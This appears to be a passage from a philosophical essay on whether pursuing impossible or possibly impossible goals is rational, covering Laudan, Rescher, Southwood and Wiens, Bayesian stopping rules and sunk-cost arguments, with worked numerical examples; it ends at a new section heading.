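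Laudan called an aim *demonstrably* utopian if logic or the laws of nature rule it out, like being in two places at once. An aim is *semantically* utopian if its supporters cannot say clearly what it is, and he thought this was often true of simplicity and elegance. It is *epistemically* utopian if they can define it but cannot tell when they have reached it. According to Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, Laudan put truth in this last group. Only demonstrably utopian aims are impossible in the sense at issue here. Laudan wrote that keeping an aim one believes to be unrealizable in principle "makes nonsense of the notion of rational action".

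Harvey Siegel objected that scientists can discover by observation that an aim is unrealizable, but not that nobody ought to pursue it. Freedman replies on Laudan's behalf that scientists do criticize aims for being unrealizable, so studying their practice would reveal a rule against pursuing such aims among their working standards. But she points out that standards change. If the rule's authority comes from scientific practice, the rule shows only that pursuing an unrealizable aim is irrational by present standards. Anyone who thinks it is always irrational has to rely on the argument from means and ends.

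Agassi (1974), in *On Pursuing the Unattainable*, argued that it is sometimes rational to attempt the impossible. He discussed the positivists' ideal of unifying science and uniting humanity through reason, which he considered very worthwhile and quite possibly impossible. This example does not settle whether it is rational to pursue a goal one knows to be impossible, because if an aim is only *possibly* impossible, p is above zero and V still counts. Doubt of this kind may be common, and *Epistemic Values in Science* concludes that Laudan's rejection of demonstrably utopian goals is sound but very limited in scope.

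### Rescher's defence of lost causes

According to McConnell's *Review of Ethical Idealism* (1989), Nicholas Rescher held in *Ethical Idealism* (1987) that pursuing a "lost cause" can be rational even for an agent who knows that success is impossible. His examples include squaring the circle and a Quaker delegation's attempt to dissuade the Nazis from persecuting Jews. He did not think that all such pursuits are rational, and offered two ways to justify one.

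An attainable goal may require the agent to pursue an unattainable one. A commander may try to win a hopeless battle in order to impress his superiors. Engineers who pursue a perfectly efficient engine may get valuable results, and politicians run for president of the United States without expecting to win. In these cases E is large enough to outweigh the cost, even though p × V is zero.

Aiming for complete success may also achieve more than aiming for less. Rescher describes an actor who tries to make every member of the audience feel anger, and a police chief who tries to abolish corruption in his force. Neither expects to succeed completely, but each gets his best result this way.

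Suppose that the chief will remove 90% of the corruption if he aims to remove all of it, and only 80% if he aims to remove 90%. Write r(a) for the result of aiming at a, so that r(100) = 90 and r(90) = 80. If he prefers less corruption to more, he should aim at 100, because he should choose the aim with the highest value of

U(r(a))

and not the one with the highest U(a). The utility of a force with no corruption at all never enters the comparison. It could be barely better than a force with 10% of the corruption left, or a thousand times better, and the chief's choice would be the same.

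His choice depends on how people respond to the aim. Suppose there is a probability q that his officers will think the target absurd and stop cooperating, in which case he will remove only 60%. If each percentage point is equally valuable, aiming at 100 is then worth 90 × (1 − q) + 60 × q, or 90 − 30q. This is more than 80, the value of aiming at 90, only if q is below one third. If aiming at 100 also raises the cost of the campaign by the equivalent of twelve points, he should aim at 90 even when q is zero, because the higher aim gains him only ten points.

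Rescher accepted that pursuing one ideal can do too much damage to others. In his example, it would be foolish to build a perfectly safe car with a top speed of 1.75 miles per hour. But in *The Uneasy Union of Ideality and Pragmatism in Inquiry*, Rescher (2008) again wrote that pursuing impossible ideals can bring enormous practical benefits.

### What the agent is really after

McConnell doubts that anyone can sincerely believe a goal is unattainable and still think he is pursuing it. If the commander thinks the battle is hopeless, perhaps he only hopes to appear to be trying to win. His choice of tactics supports this suspicion, because he thinks no plan of attack can win and so cannot choose between plans by their chance of success. If he wants to impress his superiors, he will pick the plan that looks best to them.

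Many of the presidential candidates, by contrast, surely think they have at least a slim chance. McConnell suggests that the rest want something else, such as a public forum for the interests of minorities or a say in who runs for vice president. Rescher replies that there is no further "operative difference" between pursuing a goal with a minuscule chance of success and pursuing one with no chance.

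The formula shows that a tiny chance and no chance can justify different choices. If V is 1,000,000 and p is one in 100,000, then p × V is 10, which justifies a campaign that costs up to 10 even if it has no other benefits. If p is zero, only other benefits can justify the cost. The two candidates also have reason to campaign differently, because a strategy that doubles the chance of winning helps only the candidate whose chance is above zero. Rescher is right only when p × V is too small to affect any of the agent's choices.

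Rescher has a better reply in the case of the police chief. If the chief knows that he will remove only 90% of the corruption, one could object that his real goal is 90%. Rescher answers that the chief can achieve 90% only if his goal is 100%.

It can be rational to pursue a goal one knows to be impossible, even without self-deception. Suppose a police chief knows that there are a hundred corrupt schemes in his force and that ten of them have left no evidence, but he doesn't know which ten. If he investigates all hundred, he will uncover ninety. If he decides that ninety is enough and drops ten investigations at random, he will miss, on average, nine schemes he could have uncovered, and end up with only eighty-one. Each investigation has a 90% chance of success, so he should investigate every scheme, although he is certain that he cannot uncover them all.

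McConnell could still say that the chief's real goal is to uncover as many schemes as possible. That seems right, because a chief who cared only about uncovering all hundred would have no reason to start, whereas this one will carry on after an investigation fails. But this barely weakens Rescher's argument, since the chief would pursue the same hundred investigations under either goal. The target of 100 guides his work, and the 90 schemes he expects to uncover justify it. Schmidtz's young lawyer also had a working target that differed from what she ultimately wanted, though hers was lower.

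This explanation fits the actor less well. He cannot divide his task into a hundred separate attempts, because he gives a single performance to the whole theatre. If he acts with more force only when he is really trying to make everyone angry, he must aim at something he believes he cannot achieve.

### Intending what one believes impossible

Whether it can be rational to pursue a goal one knows to be impossible depends partly on what it is to intend something. Philosophers often treat intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends to speak at a conference in February books a hotel room and keeps the dates free. If she knows that she cannot get there, these preparations are pointless. In 1987, Michael Bratman defended rational requirements on intention that reflect its role in planning. Southwood and Wiens, in *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, describe one of these requirements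 as forbidding a person to intend what she knows, or perhaps believes, she has no chance of doing.

Bratman thought that people can intend to do something without believing they will do it. In his example, someone intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but does not believe that she will, perhaps because she knows how easily she forgets. Schwenkler's *Intention as Belief* defends the stronger view, which he first proposed with Berislav Marušić, that intending to do something *is* believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. Philip Clark objects that such a belief is not enough for an intention, because a person can believe she has made up her mind when she has not. But he agrees that anyone who intends to do something thinks that she will do it.

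Despite these differences, the actor could not rationally intend to achieve his goal on any of the three accounts. On Bratman's, it would be irrational to intend what he believes to be impossible. On the other two, he would have to believe that he will do something he also believes he cannot do. Schwenkler allows that people can intend to do things that are impossible, such as squaring the circle. A geometer in 1700 could therefore have intended to square the circle, but one who has followed Lindemann's 1882 proof that it is impossible could not rationally intend to.

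Perhaps the actor's intention is conditional. Schwenkler notes that someone who intends to speak at a conference may mean to do so only if the airlines are operating and her child is well. The actor might similarly intend to make everyone angry if it can be done. But since he believes it cannot, this intention gives him nothing to do.

Trying seems less demanding than intending to succeed. However, Southwood and Wiens assume that people who try to achieve something intend to give themselves at least some chance of it, and that intention is also irrational if they know they have none. Some will reject this assumption, because a patient who is sure that her arm is paralysed may still seem to be trying to raise it when her doctor asks. Southwood and Wiens could reply that she is only trying to show the doctor what happens.

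Even if the actor can have the aim, we can still question his reason for having it. In 1983, Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about someone who would benefit from intending to drink a toxin, whether or not he later drank it. Southwood and Wiens use a version in which a demon will kill innocent people unless we form the intention now to drink some poison tomorrow. By tomorrow, the demon will already have killed or spared them, so saving them will give us no reason to drink. If we can foresee this today, it is hard to see how we could sincerely intend to drink the poison. We have an excellent reason to intend to drink it, but that is not a reason to drink it.

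They also give the example of a writer who is certain to miss a deadline but might be less late if she intended to give herself some chance of meeting it. In their view, this benefit does not make it rational for her to form that intention. At most, she could intend to cause herself to have it, perhaps by spending time with colleagues who still think the deadline is realistic. The actor could also use an indirect method, such as working himself into a mood in which he forgets how audiences behave. This may well improve his performance, but a false belief can also affect other decisions. For example, a police chief who persuaded himself that he could end all corruption might promise the public that he would.

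In the toxin puzzle, drinking the poison achieves nothing, and all the benefit comes from the intention. Rescher's chief, by contrast, benefits from what he does while he has his aim, and he has a good reason for each investigation that does not depend on uncovering every scheme. The puzzle is therefore a problem for Rescher only when, as with the actor, the benefit depends on a state of mind that the agent's beliefs would make irrational.

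### Ideals with no known limit

Cíntora argues that Laudan confused goals that no action could promote with goals that nobody can fully achieve, and condemned both. Complete social justice may be only the second kind, because people can still make a society more just. Cíntora concedes that it may be irrational to pursue a goal that one can neither reach nor approach. He defends *ideal goals*, which are valuable goals that people can approach but never reach, and compares giving them up to a tantrum over not getting everything one wants.

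In the formula, the value of getting closer is part of E. If that value is greater than the cost, pursuing the ideal is worthwhile even though p is zero. This assumes that states closer to the ideal are better. The theorem of second best and the example of the unfinished bridge are reasons to check that assumption.

Cíntora (2006), in *Are Impossible Goals Rational?*, defends impossible goals that an agent can approach "without a known limit". Cíntora argues that people often cannot replace such an ideal with the best state they can reach, because they do not know what that state is. For example, someone who seeks self-knowledge cannot say in advance how much would be enough, so she has no suitable lower target.

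In engine design, unlike in the pursuit of self-knowledge, we can calculate how close to the ideal it is possible to get. Rescher's perfectly efficient engine would turn all its heat into useful work, but thermodynamics implies that an engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin (about 327 and 27 degrees Celsius) can turn at most half its heat into work. An engineer who knows this can measure her designs against 50% and gains nothing by measuring them against 100%.

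Like the immortal with the EverBetter Wine, she can always do better by going on. But she benefits from what she learns along the way, so going on forever may be a good plan for her, although it is the worst one for him.

Cíntora also appeals to people's admiration for idealists. Socrates could have escaped from Athens after his trial, but he stayed and died to be true to his sense of justice. Soviet psychiatrists regarded dissidents as insane for pursuing political freedom at great personal cost when it seemed out of reach. If Laudan were right, Cíntora argues, these people would have been irrational, and those who admire them as idealists would be mistaken.

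This argument is weaker than the one about approachable goals. People can admire someone's courage without thinking that every choice he made was rational. The dissidents' goal was also not strictly impossible, and many of them may have thought their example would help later generations. Cíntora himself says that none of his arguments is conclusive on its own.

Another of them is that striving for an ideal can give a person lasting self-respect. In the fifth century, Saint Simeon Stylites lived for decades on top of a tall column in search of salvation. Cíntora suggests that this brought him his own esteem and other people's, but could do so only if he and his contemporaries believed he was seeking something transcendent and not just fame. Simeon presumably thought salvation was possible, so he could have this benefit without difficulty. Someone who believed it was impossible, and climbed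 the column for the self-respect, would face the same problem as the actor, because pursuing the goal for the sake of the benefit would make him lose the benefit.

### Acting for the sake of what one cannot achieve

One response to this problem is that the value lies in the act itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that actions can have *symbolic utility*, which comes from what they stand for rather than what they cause. Cíntora uses this idea to defend ideal goals, although he presents his view as an argument against both Nozick and Laudan.

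Suppose a prisoner refuses to sign a false confession, knowing that her guards will forge her signature and that nobody will ever find out. Her refusal cannot keep the confession out of court, so p is zero, and it has no other useful effects. It will also get her a harsher cell, which lowers her utility by 3. But if refusing stands for honesty, and this is worth 5 to her, she has reason to refuse. The value of the goal matters again, even though p is zero, because refusing would mean much less to her if she did not care whether the court heard the truth.

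Valuing an act for what it stands for may not require a new kind of utility. If an outcome includes everything that matters to the agent, then "I refused to lie" is already part of the outcome, and ordinary expected utility theory can count it. Adding symbolic utility would count it twice. Either way, the theory places no limit on how much an act can stand for. A gambler, for example, could claim that each losing ticket stands for hope, and nothing in the formula would show that he was wrong.

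Southwood and Wiens ask whether an agent can have a *duty* to pursue what it cannot achieve. In their main example, a repressive regime will stone a woman to death for adultery in twelve hours. Nothing can save her, and any attempt to free her would make the guards kill her at once. Many people would still feel bound not to give up on her. But under the widely held principle that "ought" implies "can", nobody can have a duty to save her.

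Rescher rejected this principle. He thought that someone who becomes unable to keep a promise still ought to keep it, even if nobody can blame him for failing. McConnell replies that this view needs a fuller account of morality, since the claim that morality requires the impossible also goes against common sense. Southwood and Wiens keep a weak form of the principle and look for a duty to *pursue* the woman's rescue that does not require achieving it.

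On their account, this cannot be a duty to try, since people who know they have no chance cannot rationally intend to give themselves one. It cannot be a duty to approximate the rescue, because no attainable outcome is much like saving her. It also cannot be a duty to do one's part in a joint effort, because that duty often depends on what others do. A surgeon, for example, has no duty to make an incision if she knows that the colleague who should stitch it has gone golfing, and that the cut alone would only give the patient a more painful death. And it cannot be a duty to change the circumstances until a rescue becomes possible, because nobody can do that.

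They propose instead a duty to *devote* oneself to saving her. People devote themselves to an outcome if they value it and, because of its value, do things that they think would help bring it about if it were feasible. Lobbying governments and protesting to the regime could count, but holding a vigil would not. Devotion doesn't require intending to save her or to give her a chance, so it avoids the irrational intention. It also gives agents what the commander lacked, a way to choose among actions that all have zero chance of success.

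Southwood and Wiens base this duty on *honouring* a value, which means showing it proper respect, rather than on *promoting* it, which means bringing about more of it. If ending factory farming is impossible, people who want to promote the avoidance of animal suffering can work for reforms that reduce it, so they have no duty to devote themselves to ending the practice altogether. Southwood and Wiens argue that this would remain true even if human psychology made such devotion the more effective way to reduce suffering, because its effectiveness would be the wrong kind of reason for it. Their view conflicts with Rescher's claim that better results can justify an impossible aim. They think the woman's case is different because only acts directed at saving her fully respect her status as a person.

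This last claim is hard to assess. Neither the protest nor the vigil can save her, and a critic could say that both show respect. The example may also seem persuasive because a protest has other effects. The woman might learn from it that people object to her treatment, or the regime might hesitate next time. If nobody would ever hear of the protest, it is much less obvious that anyone has a duty to protest.

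Even Southwood and Wiens think that duties to devote oneself to an impossible goal have limits. Someone who has carelessly missed the last flight to a friend's wedding in New Zealand should make amends rather than devote himself to getting there. They also consider a case in which people could greatly reduce racial discrimination, but only by giving up on eradicating it. They allow that these people might still have a duty to devote themselves to eradicating it, but think the reasons for reducing discrimination would outweigh that duty.

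## When does a record of failure justify stopping?

People who are thinking of giving up on a goal have usually tried for a while without success, but they are rarely certain that the goal is impossible. A failed attempt is evidence that the goal may be out of reach, and it has also used up time, money or effort that they cannot get back. Decision theory shows how much weight the evidence should have. On the standard view, the lost resources should carry no weight in the decision, but several philosophers disagree.

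### A stopping rule

Suppose a chemist is trying to make a compound that may be too unstable to exist. She initially gives it a probability p₀ of being possible. Making it would be worth B more to her than stopping without it, and each month of work costs c. If the compound is possible, she succeeds at a rate of λ a month, so her chance of success in a short period dt is λ × dt.

If the compound is possible, the chance of working for t months without success is e^(−λt). If it is impossible, failure is certain. By Bayes' theorem, her belief that it is possible after t months of failure is

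p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

The numerator is the probability that the compound is possible and she has failed anyway. The denominator is the total probability that she has failed so far.

Working for another short period costs c × dt and brings her B with probability p × λ × dt. The work is worth its cost as long as pλB is greater than c, so she should stop when her belief falls to

p\* = c / (λB)

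This rule is safe here even though it is based only on the next moment, which is often a mistake. Her belief can only fall until she succeeds, so if the next moment of work is not worthwhile, no later one will be.

Suppose B = 100, c = 2, λ = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.5. The threshold is then 2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.2. Her odds, p/(1 − p), start at 1 and must fall to 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. That happens when e^(−0.1t) = 1/4, so t = 10 ln 4, or about 14 months.

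| Months without success | Belief that the compound is possible | Expected gain from a month's work, at that rate | Value at the outset of planning to stop then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| 14 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 16.1 |
| 24 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 12.4 |
| 36 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

When she stops, there is still a one-in-five chance that the compound is possible. Working longer would reduce the risk of giving up on something achievable, but not by enough to justify the extra months.

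Each doubling of her starting odds delays the stopping date by only about seven months, so if she had begun with a belief of 0.9, she should work for about 36 months. Either a higher or a lower λ can make the date earlier. At a rate of 0.2 she should stop after 11 months, because failure is stronger evidence that the goal is unreachable when success would have come quickly. At 0.05 she should stop after only eight, because each month of work has too small a chance of success. These figures count only success by the method she has in mind, so any chance of success by an unforeseen route would have to be added.

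### When success keeps paying

The chemist's work ends when she succeeds, but many successes go on producing benefits. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies this kind of case. A bandit here, named after slot machines, is a choice between options with uncertain payoffs. The safe option pays a steady income s. The risky option pays nothing if it is bad. If it is good, it pays lump sums that arrive randomly at rate λ and provide an average income of g.

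Someone who cared only about immediate income would abandon the risky option when her belief that it was good fell to s/g. Suppose that the safe option pays 2 a month and that a good risky option pays 100 at a time, at a rate of 0.1 a month. Then g is 10 and s/g is 0.2, the same as the chemist's threshold. But the first payment also proves that the option is good, so she can expect to receive 10 a month from then on instead of 2. If r is the rate at which she discounts future income, this change is worth (g − s)/r. At the belief where she should stop, the income she gives up by trying equals the expected value of this discovery:

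s − gp = λp(g − s)/r

Writing μ for r/λ and solving for p gives the cutoff for a single agent, which Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) derive in an earlier version of the paper:

p\* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

If r is 0.01 a month, the cutoff is 0.2/9, or about 0.022. Starting from a belief of 0.5, she should try for about 38 months instead of 14.

The chemist's rule gives the same answer if B includes everything that success would bring. The first payment is worth 100 and the later change in income is worth 8/0.01 = 800, so B is 900 and the threshold is 2/(0.1 × 900), or 0.022. An investor who compares the monthly cost with the first payment alone will stop much too soon. A less patient investor, with r at 0.1, should stop at 0.11, after about 21 months.

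A record of failure can also be public, as when several laboratories work on the same question and see each other's results. Each laboratory is tempted to let the others do the costly work. Cripps and colleagues found that in the equilibrium where all the laboratories behave alike, they stop at the cutoff for a single agent, so adding laboratories does not increase the total amount of work. If two laboratories counted each other's gains as their own, the right-hand side of the cutoff equation would double. With r at 0.01, they would go on until their belief fell to 0.012, after about 44 months of combined work.

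### When the chance of success changes

So far λ has been constant, but it will fall if the chemist tries her most promising methods first. Suppose it drops from 0.1 to 0.05 after six months. Her threshold then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and since her belief has already fallen to 0.35, she should stop at once. That is eight months earlier than if λ had stayed constant, even though she is more confident that the compound is possible than she would have been at 14 months.

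If λ rises, she can stop too early by looking only at the next moment. Suppose she needs six months to build her apparatus, with no chance of success until it is ready, and then succeeds at a rate of 0.2. She would never begin if she used the month-by-month test. But the experiments are worth 29 to her once the apparatus is ready, and building it costs only 12, so she should begin. She should stop if she has not succeeded about 11 months after finishing it. She learns nothing about whether the compound is possible while building the apparatus, so her belief should still be 0.5 when it is ready.

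When someone searches a finite list, each failure can also raise the chance that the next attempt succeeds. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) describes how the chemist Tu Youyou went through some 2,000 traditional Chinese recipes before she identified a treatment for malaria. To simplify, suppose there is a probability of 0.5 that exactly one recipe works, and otherwise none does. The first recipe has one chance in 4,000 of working. After 1,000 failures, the probability that any recipe works has fallen to a third, but it is divided among only 1,000 recipes, so the next has one chance in 3,000. If only the last recipe remains, its chance is one in 2,001. If every test costs the same, anyone who was right to test the first recipe should therefore keep testing until one works or the list runs out, even though she grows more pessimistic about the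 whole search with each failure.

An agent may also learn nothing from its failures because it already knows the odds. A player who pays 1 to throw a fair die, and wins 10 if it shows a six, has an expected gain of 10/6 − 1, or about 0.67. If she has lost fifty times in a row and still has no doubt that the die is fair, the next throw is worth as much to her as the first.

In other cases, working on a project improves it. Kudinova (2023) contrasts this with standard models, in which an agent who hears no good news for long enough is certain to give up. Suppose each month of the chemist's work has a 3% chance of turning an impossible project into a possible one, perhaps because she finds a way to stabilize the compound. Failure lowers her belief that the project is possible, and the chance of improvement raises it. The two effects balance at 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, which is above her threshold of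 0.2, so she should keep going however long she has failed. If the monthly chance of improvement were 1%, her belief would fall toward 0.1, and she should stop when it reached 0.2.

### A bridge with a doubtful last span

The town that wanted a four-span bridge faces a related decision if it is unsure whether the riverbed will support the fourth span. As before, each span costs 10, the finished bridge is worth 100, and each abandoned span does harm of 5. Let q be the probability that the fourth span will hold, and suppose the town can find out only by paying to build it. If the span fails, three useless spans remain. For a town that has built k spans, the expected value of going on to the end is

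100q − 10 × (4 − k) − 15 × (1 − q)

and stopping is worth −5k. Going on is better when 115q is greater than 55 − 15k.

| Spans built | Lowest q that justifies going on | The same, if abandoned spans did no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.087 | 0.10 |

The harm from an unfinished bridge makes the town more cautious about starting and less willing to stop once it has built three spans. Before work begins, the town can avoid the harm by not building. Once three spans are standing, it can avoid the harm only by finishing, which gives it another reason to continue.

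If q is 0.3, starting would be a mistake, with an expected loss of 20.5. But if three spans are already built, finishing is better than stopping by 24.5. An official who says that the town has come too far to stop may be right if she means that only 10 remains to be paid, but she commits the sunk cost fallacy if she means that 30 has already been spent. The two reasons lead to different decisions when q is 0.05. Finishing is then worse than stopping by 4.25, whether the first three spans cost 30 or 300.

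One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the town got its three spans for free. Walton's *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste* discusses a woman who has paid for half a canal and is deciding whether to complete it. An economist would tell her to choose as if the half-canal were a natural feature of the landscape. Walton also mentions a senator who defended a public works programme by arguing that stopping it would waste the $1.1 billion already invested. That figure alone doesn't show whether the rest of the programme was worth its remaining cost.

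Past spending can still be useful evidence. If the first three spans cost twice the estimate, the fourth probably will too. Past spending can also be evidence for continuing. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* argues that what people once paid for something reflects how much they thought it was worth, and they may have known things the present decision-maker does not. But an official who has the original surveys should consult them instead, since the price is only an indirect sign of what the surveys found.

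If the spans can be built in any order, the town might also avoid much of the problem by building the doubtful one first. It would then risk only 10 before learning whether the bridge was possible. Starting would be worthwhile if 70q were greater than 10, which requires a probability of only about 0.14.

### Why past costs might not count

Steele (1996) bases the standard view on opportunity cost. The cost of an action is whatever the agent gives up by taking it. An agent can't give up what is already gone, so only future costs can bear on a decision.

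In *Sunk Costs*, Bass sets out another argument for this view before criticizing it. A couple have paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit for a weekend at a resort. Halfway there, both feel unwell and realize they would enjoy the weekend more at home. A second couple are also halfway there and have the same preferences, expectations and money, but they never paid a deposit because they started with $100 less. The second couple should clearly turn back. Since everything relevant to expected utility is the same for both couples, the first should too.

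Bass objects that the same argument would show that promises do not matter. Suppose a man promises a dying friend something that nobody else knows about. Under the theory, he should do the same thing as someone with the same preferences and prospects who made no promise. A defender of promises might say that the man values being someone who keeps his word, and would lose this by breaking it. But then the couple could say that they value being people who do not waste deposits. Bass concludes that the theory is incomplete, though he does not think that the couple should drive on.

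A promise differs from a deposit because it gives another person a claim on whoever made it. This is a moral reason to treat the two cases differently, and it does not come from expected utility theory. We therefore cannot use the theory to condemn honouring sunk costs without a further view about which preferences are reasonable.

Kauppinen (2020), in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, tries to supply one. Suppose someone paid $120 to see one band and then receives a free ticket for a band she prefers, playing the same night. She could coherently prefer to see the band she likes less *and* use the ticket she paid for, but Kauppinen thinks this preference is irrational because using the ticket does her no good. On this account, a past investment is a sunk cost only if nothing the agent can do will make a noticeable difference to its value for her. Agents should ignore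 sunk costs in this sense, but not every past investment is one.

The parallel-case argument also assumes that the agent can compare all its options. According to IESE Business School, the psychologists Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue that people's preferences are often incomplete, and that when they are, sticking to a choice can be rational because it brings consistency. Someone who cannot say whether medicine or law would suit her better still has to choose, and if she reconsidered every year she might qualify in neither. This is a reason to stay with medicine only as long as law does not seem clearly better. It does not give the couple on the way to the resort a reason to continue, because they know they would rather be at home.

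### Using sunk costs to bind oneself

Nozick thought that a tendency to honour sunk costs could be useful. In a passage that Walton quotes, he imagines wanting to go to many plays and concerts in a year, but knowing that he will often feel too lazy when the evening comes. He buys tickets in advance, even though he could get them at the door, because not wanting to waste the money will make him go more often.

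This is a good reason to buy the tickets, but it may not be a reason to use them. If going out on a particular evening would be good for him despite his laziness, he already has a reason to go, apart from the money. If he has a fever and would be better off in bed, the money does not change that. Doody points out in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* that it can be sensible to exploit one's own future irrationality. But as in Kavka's toxin puzzle, benefiting from being disposed to do something need not give one a reason to do it.

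Walton goes further and treats many appeals to sunk costs as rational precommitment. He compares them to a legislature binding itself by law and to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. But the ropes would have held Ulysses even if he cared nothing for the past, whereas Nozick is still free to stay at home, and his tickets influence him only if he cares about money he cannot recover.

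A defender could reply that Nozick should judge his policy of using the tickets as a whole, not each evening separately. The policy may well be good for him. If so, the concerts he will hear justify it, and he would have the same reason to follow it if the tickets had been a gift. The price helps only because he finds it easier to stick to a policy he has paid for.

### Redeeming a sacrifice

In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Kelly offers a different defence. We cannot change what people sacrificed, but we may be able to affect whether their sacrifices achieved anything. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), someone might prefer that others' significant sacrifices for a cause not be in vain. That preference can give her a reason to continue that she would not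 have had if nobody had made those sacrifices.

Suppose a worker died while building the first three spans of the bridge, and the residents place a value of 30 on his work having contributed to something. Continuing is worthwhile if q × (115 + 30) is greater than 10, so the lowest acceptable probability of success falls from 0.087 to 0.069. The extra value counts only if the bridge succeeds. If the fourth span is impossible, no past sacrifice, however great, can justify trying to build it on these grounds, and any further deaths would also be in vain. Kelly's argument can therefore justify accepting a lower chance of success, but not continuing a war that is certain to be lost.

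The preference can also trap the people who have it. Suppose a general can win a war worth 60 with one successful offensive. Each offensive causes losses of 10 and is known to have a one in ten chance of success. The expected gain is 6, which is less than the losses, so he should not attack. Suppose he attacks anyway and keeps failing. Each failure adds 10 to the value of victory, because there are more deaths to redeem, and so raises the expected gain by 1. After five failures the expected gain is 11, and attacking has become worthwhile by his own standards. From then on, every failure strengthens his reason to continue. Anyone who accepts Kelly's preference therefore needs some limit on how much redemption can be worth.

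In *Sunk Costs* (Crooked Timber, 2004), the philosopher Brian Weatherson notes that Kelly defends actions usually described as honouring sunk costs more than he defends honouring sunk costs itself. Expected utility theory can count the residents' concern for the worker as part of the outcome, just as it could count the prisoner's refusal to lie. The residents would still be honouring sunk costs by Doody's definition, under which a person does so if, other things being equal, she would have chosen differently had she never incurred the costs. The disagreement is partly about whether honouring sunk costs in this sense is a mistake.

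Kauppinen gives examples in which later choices seem to change the value of a person's own past. Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction, can work either with immigrants or with young people who abuse drugs. He would be equally successful and happy in either job, and do equal good. Kauppinen thinks he still has a reason to choose the young people, because his years of addiction would then have given him something useful. To rule out that Jerry only wants to avoid future regret, we can imagine that both offers come with a pill that makes him forget the addiction. In another example, a biologist has campaigned successfully against a company's animal feed for nine years when the company makes her a tempting offer. Accepting it would undo what she achieved.

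These examples are persuasive, but in each the options are equally good for the agent if we consider only the future. They suggest that the past can break a tie, but they do not show how much future happiness Jerry should give up to redeem his past. Someone thinking of abandoning a failing project usually needs to know how to make that tradeoff.

### Telling a good story about oneself

Doody starts by noting that people feel pressure to honour some sunk costs and not others. Someone who has bought a $100 opera ticket may feel that she ought to go, even though she would now rather stay at home. She would feel no such pressure if a clerk had mistakenly given her the ticket instead of a $100 note, although she would have lost the same amount. And no one who has rented an expensive raincoat for a camping trip feels obliged to wear it in bright sunshine.

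Doody explains the difference with the idea of *diachronic misfortune*. A person suffers it when her choices have led to an outcome she likes less than one she could have reached by choosing differently. She need not have been irrational, since a sensible bet can lose. If the ticket-holder stays at home, it is obvious that she would have been better off keeping her $100. If she goes, she can let others believe, and perhaps believe herself, that she wanted to see the opera all along. The camper has no such option, because everyone can see that it isn't raining. In the case of the mistaken change, the ticket-holder never decided to buy the ticket, so she has no such decision to defend.

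According to Doody, people who depend on cooperation have good reason to want such a story. They need others to find them understandable, and a person who often loses bets or changes her mind may seem a less attractive partner. Honouring sunk costs to satisfy this desire need not be irrational, provided nothing more important outweighs it. Doody thinks Kelly's account does not obviously cover these cases. Someone who bought the ticket only to have the option of going never had a fixed goal of seeing the opera, so it is unclear what her going would redeem.

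Doody raises the obvious objection that this changes the subject. Someone who is offered a large sum to poke himself in the eye may be rational to do it, but that does not show that eye-poking is a rational pursuit. Similarly, an economist can accept that reputation is a future benefit and still say that past costs do not count. The argument is more important as an explanation of why past costs feel as though they should count.

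It also gives people a reason to hide failures from those who pay for them. A manager who continues a hopeless project may protect her reputation while the firm pays for the work. That reason disappears once everyone knows the goal is unreachable, because continuing then exposes the original mistake.

### When past costs count against going on

Some philosophers think that past losses can be a reason to stop, at least when other people have suffered them. In *Moral Sunk Costs*, Lazar imagines a runaway trolley heading towards five people. An agent can pull a lever that has an even chance of stopping it safely. If it fails, the trolley kills one person on a side track and loops back towards the five, by which time another person is on the side track. Lazar assumes that saving five people justifies at most one expected death. He asks whether the agent may pull the lever again after the first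 pull has killed someone.

On what Lazar calls the *Quota View*, he may not pull the lever again, because the total would be one actual death plus 0.5 expected deaths, which is more than the goal can justify. On the *Prospective View*, he should consider only future outcomes, and since the odds are the same as before, he may pull the lever as often as he needs to.

Both views have uncomfortable results. Suppose that after the first death, the next person on the side track risks losing only a finger. Under the Quota View, the agent would still be forbidden to pull the lever, so five people would die. Under the Prospective View, he could keep pulling it however many people he had already killed. Pulling the lever until the trolley stops would kill one person on average, but it has a 1 in 64 chance of killing more than the five people it saves.

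Lazar proposes a *Discount View*, in which the agent's reasons to save the five weaken with each failure but never fall below a certain level. Suppose the highest risk he may impose starts at one expected death, falls to 0.6 after one person has died and to 0.4 after two, and never falls below 0.2. If the risk is 0.5, he may pull the lever a second time but not a third. He may always impose a risk of one in a thousand, because that is below 0.2.

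This fits most people's reactions to the examples, but it is harder to explain why the reasons should weaken. The five people have as much to lose as they did at the start. If the agent walked away after two deaths and a stranger took over the lever, the stranger would face the same odds without having harmed anyone. It would be odd if the five had a better claim to the stranger's help than to the agent's.

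The trolley example also removes the most common reason for stopping, which is doubt that another attempt could work. The agent in the example knows the exact odds, but anyone who had seen a real lever fail several times would begin to doubt that it worked. Under the Prospective View, past failures can count as evidence, so even someone who ignored all past losses would eventually have to stop pulling the lever.

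## How much should the chance of unforeseen success count?

The chemist's stopping rule leaves out the chance that she will succeed by some method she has not thought of yet. People who refuse to give up often appeal to this chance. It is above zero for almost any project, including many that nobody should continue, so an agent needs some idea of how large it is and what it is worth.

### Seeing no way and there being no way

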